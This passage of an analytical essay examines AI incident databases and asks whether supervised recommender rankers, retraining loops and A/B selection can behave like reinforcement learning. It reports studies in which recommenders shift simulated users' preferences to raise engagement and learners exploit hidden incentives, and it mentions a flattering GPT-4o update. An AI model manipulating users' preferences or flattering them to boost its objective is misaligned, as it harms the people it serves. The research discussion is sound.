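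The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds its database from news stories. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards stories that seem irrelevant, and a larger one checks whether the rest describe actual or possible harm. Another model then writes the summary and other details from three articles about each event. The fields in one entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Data Centers Threaten Water Supply in Germany, Study Warns* (2026), include industry, type of harm and "AI system task". Any of the four kinds of system could perform a task such as recommending videos.

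The OECD's monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and technical explanations usually take much longer to appear. The SEC published its findings on Knight Capital's router in 2013, the year after the failure. The OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably be recorded as a separate event, so the explanation might never reach the original entry. It plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help it capture these explanations.

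The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the categories as severity, legal risk level, general cause, and domain and subdomain of risk. The cause covers whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The tracker also records a system's primary purpose, such as making deepfake videos.

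MIT tested this approach on ten incidents. Two human reviewers classified them independently, then settled on final answers to compare with the models' answers. On severity, the reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After changes to the instructions, the best model agreed with the final answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

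This test measures how consistently people and models read the reports, not whether the reports are right. MIT told its reviewers to ignore anything they knew about an incident from outside the reports. If the tracker had a technique field and a report wrongly said that a "self-learning" feed used RL, two reviewers could agree on the label and both be wrong. A language model would have the same problem, and its label would look as authoritative as one based on an engineering paper.

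### Fields that would prevent misattribution

These gaps are part of a wider lack of agreement about what incident records are for. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that nobody had applied any one taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database. Proposed reporting forms also ask for different technical details. The European Commission asks for product identifiers and software versions, CSET asks for documents describing the model and its data, and the OECD focuses more on how people were using the system.

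Recording five fields would prevent most of the errors described here. Four of them match entries in the verdicts on earlier cases, and only "status" is new. The table shows all five for three of the incidents.

| Field | Flash crash | YouTube Kids | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Waddell & Reed's sell program | Recommendations in the app | Game-playing program |
| Date | 6 May 2010 | 2015 to 2018 | December 2016 |
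| Status | In use | In use | Experiment |
| Technique | Rule-based system | Cannot be determined | Reinforcement learning |
| Basis | Document: CFTC and SEC findings | News reports, no description of training | Document: OpenAI's own account |

The flash crash would need further rows for Sarao's program and the high-frequency traders' systems. The "Status" field would also allow "hypothetical", for stories like the Air Force drone. The "Technique" field should offer a short list of training methods. Sidhu and colleagues worry that a list of technologies drawn up before transformers existed would now put most incidents under "other". A list of training methods should last longer, because engineers can train a transformer with supervised learning, RL or both.

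"Basis", the most important of the five, should name the document that describes the system or state that the annotator inferred the technique from similar cases. An inferred label should never count as evidence for another label. In the example of the four feeds, this rule would have stopped the newspaper's mistake at the first entry.

The people who run the databases can reasonably reply that outsiders seldom know how a system worked. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the public from facts that even the company cannot obtain, for example because it has lost its logs. Compulsory reporting would help with the first problem but would not fully solve the second. They add that a system may change several times during a long incident, so even an accurate label may apply to only part of the incident.

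This is a good reason to expect many entries of "cannot be determined", but a weaker reason to record guesses. Guesses still have some value, because a developer building a face recognition system may learn something from a list of similar systems that probably failed in the same way, even if a few of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are a greater risk when people use them as evidence about a technique, such as in arguments about what RL does in the world.

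A more serious objection is that checking engineering papers and regulators' orders for more than 1,300 incidents would take a great deal of skilled work. CSET's project ended after about 300. The database could start with entries that already have a technology label and a technical document among their reports. The flash crash entry already includes the regulators' findings, which are all an editor would need to correct the date and replace "regression" with "conditional logic".

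## Whether a supervised ranker can behave like reinforcement learning

Recording the right technique for each incident would matter little if every technique led to the same behaviour. Interconnects argues that ordinary machine learning also produces systems that change in response to their own effects, whatever the engineers call the training method. A company releases a model, collects data on how people respond, and trains the next model on those data hours or weeks later, and this repeats over many rounds. If so, a supervised ranker that spreads outrage might be evidence about reinforcement learning (RL).

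The argument that a supervised ranker can behave like reinforcement learning is partly right. Retraining can make a ranker amplify its own effects, but it does not make the ranker plan. Behavior closer to planning can appear when a company also chooses between versions of the ranker based on what users do later.

### What Russell's claim needs

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell claims that feeds maximise clicks by making users more predictable. He gives the example of people with extreme political views, whose clicks are easier to predict. He writes that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind.

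A hypothetical reader clicks on 5% of the hobby posts in her feed and 3% of the angry political posts, but a month of seeing only angry posts would raise her click rate on them to 20%. Compared with showing her hobby posts, showing her angry posts would get about two fewer clicks per 100 posts at first and 15 more after that month.

A system can learn to do this only if its objective covers several steps, so that later clicks can outweigh the early loss. It also needs exploration, because some readers must see a long run of angry posts before the log can contain data on what follows. And training has to credit this month's posts with next month's clicks. A greedy ranker trained once on a fixed log has none of these, so it compares 5% with 3% and shows the hobby posts.

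Supervised training also has a different target from the one Russell describes. It reduces prediction error, and even a perfect model has an average squared error of p × (1 − p) on a reader who clicks with probability p, which is 0.0475 at a click rate of 5% and 0.16 at 20%. If training could reduce this error by changing the reader, the simplest change would be to stop her clicking at all, because a reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable.

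### Retraining on data the ranker has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies supervised models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, default becomes more likely. A feed can have a similar effect when it puts the posts with the highest predictions in the most prominent positions.

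Their simplest example, a biased coin, translates easily to a video app. Suppose half the viewers are football fans. Left alone, fans finish a football clip 60% of the time and other viewers 40%. The model predicts 50% plus θ for fans and 50% minus θ for the rest. The app places a clip more prominently for viewers who are likely to finish it, which moves the true rates a little further apart:

true rate for fans = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 × θ

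The first model learns from the original data and predicts 60% for fans, so θ is 0.10. Once the app uses this model, fans finish 62% of the time. The next model predicts 62%, which raises the true rate to 62.4%. With further retraining, both the predicted and true rates settle at 62.5%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model at that point performatively stable, because training on the data it produces gives the same model again.

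The stable model is accurate, but it does not have the smallest possible error. A model that predicted 66.7% for fans would push their true rate up to 63.3%. Its predictions would be too high, but viewers' behaviour would be easier to predict, and the average squared error would fall from 0.2344 to 0.2333. A system that accounted for its own influence would therefore predict 66.7%. Retraining stops at 62.5% because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

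In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish "learning" (fitting the current data) from "steering" (moving people towards behaviour that suits the model). Russell's claim is about steering. They add that finding the best model for steering can require exploration, because data from one release do not show how people would respond to another. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never give a reason to change it.

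Perdomo and colleagues point out, however, that RL can count as a case of performative prediction, because a policy affects which situations it later encounters. Retraining then resembles collecting a batch of data under one policy and finding the best policy for that batch. The resemblance is weaker for a click ranker, whose labels cover only one step.

The paper's evidence consists of theorems and a simulation. The simulation used the credit records of 18,357 people and let simulated loan applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model and failed to settle when they responded strongly. The study did not involve a live platform.

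### How retraining can change the order of a feed

In the football example retraining changed the predictions by only a few percentage points. It can do more when some videos gain more from a good position than others. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time as an example and gives this rule for the prediction after each round:

next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

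Here s is the number of minutes people would watch a video regardless of the prediction, and b is the extra viewing that each predicted minute causes through better placement. Engineers can set the penalty δ to pull predictions towards zero. With no penalty and b between 0 and 1, the prediction settles at s / (1 − b).

Suppose a lecture has an s of 2 minutes and a b of 0.2. A clip of a street fight has an s of 1 minute but a b of 0.7, because people rarely look for it but keep watching when it starts playing. Neither video has been promoted before the first round.

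| Training round | Predicted minutes, lecture | Predicted minutes, fight clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| Eventually | 2.50 | 3.33 |

From the fourth round, a greedy ranker puts the fight clip first. Each round, the ranker is only fitted to the newest viewing times, and the clip can reach first place without any viewer's tastes changing. Someone watching the feed might well say that the algorithm had discovered that fights hold people's attention.

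Hardt proves that if b is the same for every video, retraining with a large enough penalty converges to predictions proportional to s, even when the feedback is very strong. The final order of the videos therefore reflects what people would watch anyway. This guarantee doesn't hold when b varies, but a penalty may still help. With δ at 1, the predictions settle at 1.11 for the lecture and 0.77 for the clip, so the lecture stays first. Both predictions are too low, but the ranking depends only on their order.

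Engineers can use the same rule to estimate b from three successive versions of a model, by dividing the second change in a prediction by the first. The lecture's prediction rose by 0.40 and then by 0.08, which gives 0.2. The clip's rose by 0.70 and then by 0.49, which gives 0.7. The method assumes that nothing else changes viewing between versions, so holidays and news events would make the estimates rough on a real platform. Hardt's results are mathematical and do not come from a live feed.

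Researchers have measured how position affects clicks on real services. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments in which consistently ranking a top search result lower distorted its traffic by up to 66%. These figures support the idea that a ranker influences its own data, but they don't show that it changes what people want, since somebody may click on the first result only because it comes first.

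### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

The best recent evidence from a working feed is a randomised experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). A large short-video platform wanted people to use the app less late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

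Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use rose by 2.18%, although the campaign was meant to reduce both. The increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and so had gained little data on whether they would watch them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system went on to recommend more videos of that kind. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". Staff had accidentally done what a bandit does on purpose when it shows a post with an uncertain estimate.

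The explanation is plausible, and Luo and colleagues support it with changes in the feed's recommendations after the campaign. Habit may account for part of the effect, because somebody who has spent a week watching videos at 3 a.m. may continue without the recommender's help. The role of retraining is also uncertain. If one model served both groups, changes to its shared parameters would have affected the control group too, so the lasting difference between the groups would have come mainly from what the system stored about each user, such as their viewing history. A fixed model that takes recent history as input, as X's Phoenix does, could produce some of the same effect.

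On either reading, a recommender on a real platform responded to changes in its own data, and people used the app more as a result. The explanation doesn't require the recommender to have looked ahead. A supervised ranker with a one-step target could match an RL policy at learning that a viewer likes celebrity videos.

### Short-sighted systems in simulation

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a fourth co-author later tested the idea of preference change on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy.

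The researchers trained one policy to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. They then used three methods to score the items users chose.

| Items scored by | Short-sighted policy | Long-horizon RL |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

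Long-horizon RL got more engagement by changing users' preferences so much that the recommended items had almost no value by their original preferences. The short-sighted policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less. Its training did not reward changing users' tastes, but each recommendation changed them slightly anyway.

An earlier abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), warned that making a system short-sighted would not prevent unwanted shifts. That conclusion is reasonable, but extending it to supervised rankers requires a further inference, because Carroll and colleagues trained both policies with the same RL algorithm. Their short-sighted policy is closer to a contextual bandit than to a model that predicts clicks from a log.

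The simulation also can't show how large such shifts are among real people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which RL's incentive to change preferences would affect its behavior, and they say not every real setting will have this property. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a person who clicks on everything eventually drifts towards the recommended opinions, but a person who clicks less often as the drift grows can keep it within a chosen limit. Russell's argument treats the user's mind as something the algorithm acts on, whereas in this model users can also influence the algorithm by changing what they click.

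### Hidden incentives

A system may have an incentive to change its users that its training never responds to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden and uses small tests to find out which kinds of training reveal it.

In one test, a supervised model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. If each number normally has a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every round lowers this total to about 1.25, because it adds about 0.25 to the error on the second number but removes the error on the first.

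An ordinary supervised learner almost never found this trick. Each update used only the current round's errors, so nothing connected a high prediction now with a smaller error later. This is good evidence that training a model on data it has influenced does not by itself teach it to exploit that influence.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' training settings. The error measure stayed the same, but with large populations many learners began to predict more than 0.5. Learners that happened to make high predictions had smaller errors at selection time, so the method copied them. Selection between learners therefore rewarded results over a longer period than each learner's own training did.

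Setting the discount factor to 0 was not a complete safeguard either. In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but reduced the next round's reward by 1. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect. Yet a Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0 and 10% random exploration cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

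The system usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience came in streaks. A streak of cooperation earned 0 per round and a streak of defection earned −0.5. The system was not planning, but its estimates mixed the value of a move with the value of the situation that earlier, similar moves had created.

A supervised ranker might make the same mistake. Suppose an app usually shows a viewer cookery videos, and a week of them leaves her more willing to watch anything. If the model has no data on her mood, it may attribute her extra viewing to the cookery video on the screen. It would then favour cookery partly for a delayed benefit, even though its training target covers only one step. This is an inference from a toy game, and the effect in a real feed could be negligible.

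Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers return more often when the top article suits them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, the experiment shows how selection can increase such changes but not whether real readers would change.

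### Product experiments as an outer learning loop

Technology companies make a similar selection by hand when they keep the winner of each A/B test and build the next versions from it. If they judge the tests by retention, they are choosing rankers by their later effects.

| Arrangement | Looks beyond the next click | Explores | Credits later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy ranker, trained once | No | No | No |
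| Greedy ranker, retrained | No | Only by accident or through staff | No, apart from possible misattribution |
| Greedy ranker, with staff selecting versions by retention | For the length of the test | Between versions | To whole versions |
| Full RL | As far as the discount factor allows | Often | To individual actions |

Suppose staff try comment weights of 10, 15 and 20, and the shares of users who return the following week are 60.0%, 60.2% and 60.4%. They keep 20, then try 25 and 30. After several rounds, the feed may be full of arguments because arguments bring people back to defend themselves. This can happen even though none of the models predicted return visits and nobody at the company decided to promote arguments. Russell's description of an algorithm that learns to change people fits this combination of staff and software better than the ranker alone.

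This kind of selection happens on real platforms. Test results led Facebook to weaken its demotion of "bad for the world" posts and helped persuade OpenAI to release the flattering GPT-4o update. But the public evidence does not show that repeated selection has taught a feed to change users' tastes. A version might improve retention simply because it finds better posts or loads faster.

The outer loop is also much cruder than RL. A company that runs 1,000 tests a year gets 1,000 results, whereas Facebook retrained its notification system daily on tens of millions of records. A thousand results may be enough to tune a few dozen weights, but the company could not use them to work out which post, shown to a particular person today, would make her angrier next month.

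For tuning weights, though, a crude method may work nearly as well as RL, since RL only slightly beat an ordinary search method in Kuaishou's live test.

Tests also miss effects that take longer than the test. If a version makes people return more often for two weeks but cancel their accounts after two months, a two-week experiment will favour it. Interconnects repeats a story that Facebook staff used to stop tests early when the winner seemed obvious, but warns that the details may not be accurate. If true, the habit would have favoured versions with quick effects. Experiments on small groups of users also miss the reactions of publishers, who adapt their posts to the ranking most people get.

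Krueger and colleagues tested a possible remedy called context swapping, in which learners keep trading places so that none benefits from changes it has made to its environment. A company could similarly rotate versions of its feed between groups of users. If a version made people anxious in the first week, they would be moved to another version before their extra visits could count in its favor. The technique largely worked in the small tests but failed in the simulated news recommender. Swapping would also prevent a good version from getting credit for leaving users more satisfied.

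### What a wrong label changes

If a news story blames reinforcement learning for the spread of abusive posts, and company documents later show that the system was a supervised ranker, some of the story's conclusions may still be right.

| Conclusion | With a supervised ranker | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The company's measure of success favoured harmful posts | Can still be right | The weights, or a test that changes them |
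| The feed amplified its own effects | Can still be right | Retraining or user histories, and a measured effect of placement |
| The ranker planned several steps ahead | Does not follow | A training target that credits later outcomes |
| The system learned to manipulate people | Does not follow | Credit for changes in users, and proof that users changed |
| A new reward or a shorter horizon would fix it | Does not follow | An RL policy trained on that reward |

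The conclusion about harm survives because a bad objective, such as Facebook's heavy weight on comments, does not need RL to cause damage.

The conclusion that the ranker plans ahead fails unless someone shows what led it to favor long-term results. The company could have caused this by keeping the versions that brought more users back, but showing that would take evidence from its experiments as well as the ranker's code. A claim of deliberate manipulation also needs evidence of what staff knew, which the ranker's training method can't provide. If staff learn that a version brings people back by making them anxious and release it anyway, the manipulation is deliberate and they are responsible for it.

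The right fix also depends on the mechanism. If a supervised ranker amplifies videos that gain most from a good position, engineers can penalise large predictions or collect some data from random placements. If product tests select for unhealthy habits, the company needs to measure success differently in those tests, because retraining the ranker would not change what the tests select for.

Even for RL, shortening the horizon may not be the best fix. Carroll and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences or from those they would have had with random recommendations. Of these policies, the long-horizon one scored 16.05 on the three measures combined, and the short-horizon one scored 12.90. The longer horizon seems to have helped the policy avoid preference shifts once its objective penalized them. The result comes from simulated users,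 and the researchers judged the policies by the same measures they had used in training.

A platform could test which mechanism changes its users by randomly assigning them to a frozen ranker, a ranker retrained daily on their group's data, or a ranker retrained the same way whose versions staff also select by retention. After six months, it would show everyone the same random posts for a day and compare their choices. If choices had drifted further under daily retraining alone than under the frozen ranker, retraining would be the likely cause. If they had drifted further only in the group where staff also selected versions, that selection would be the likely cause.
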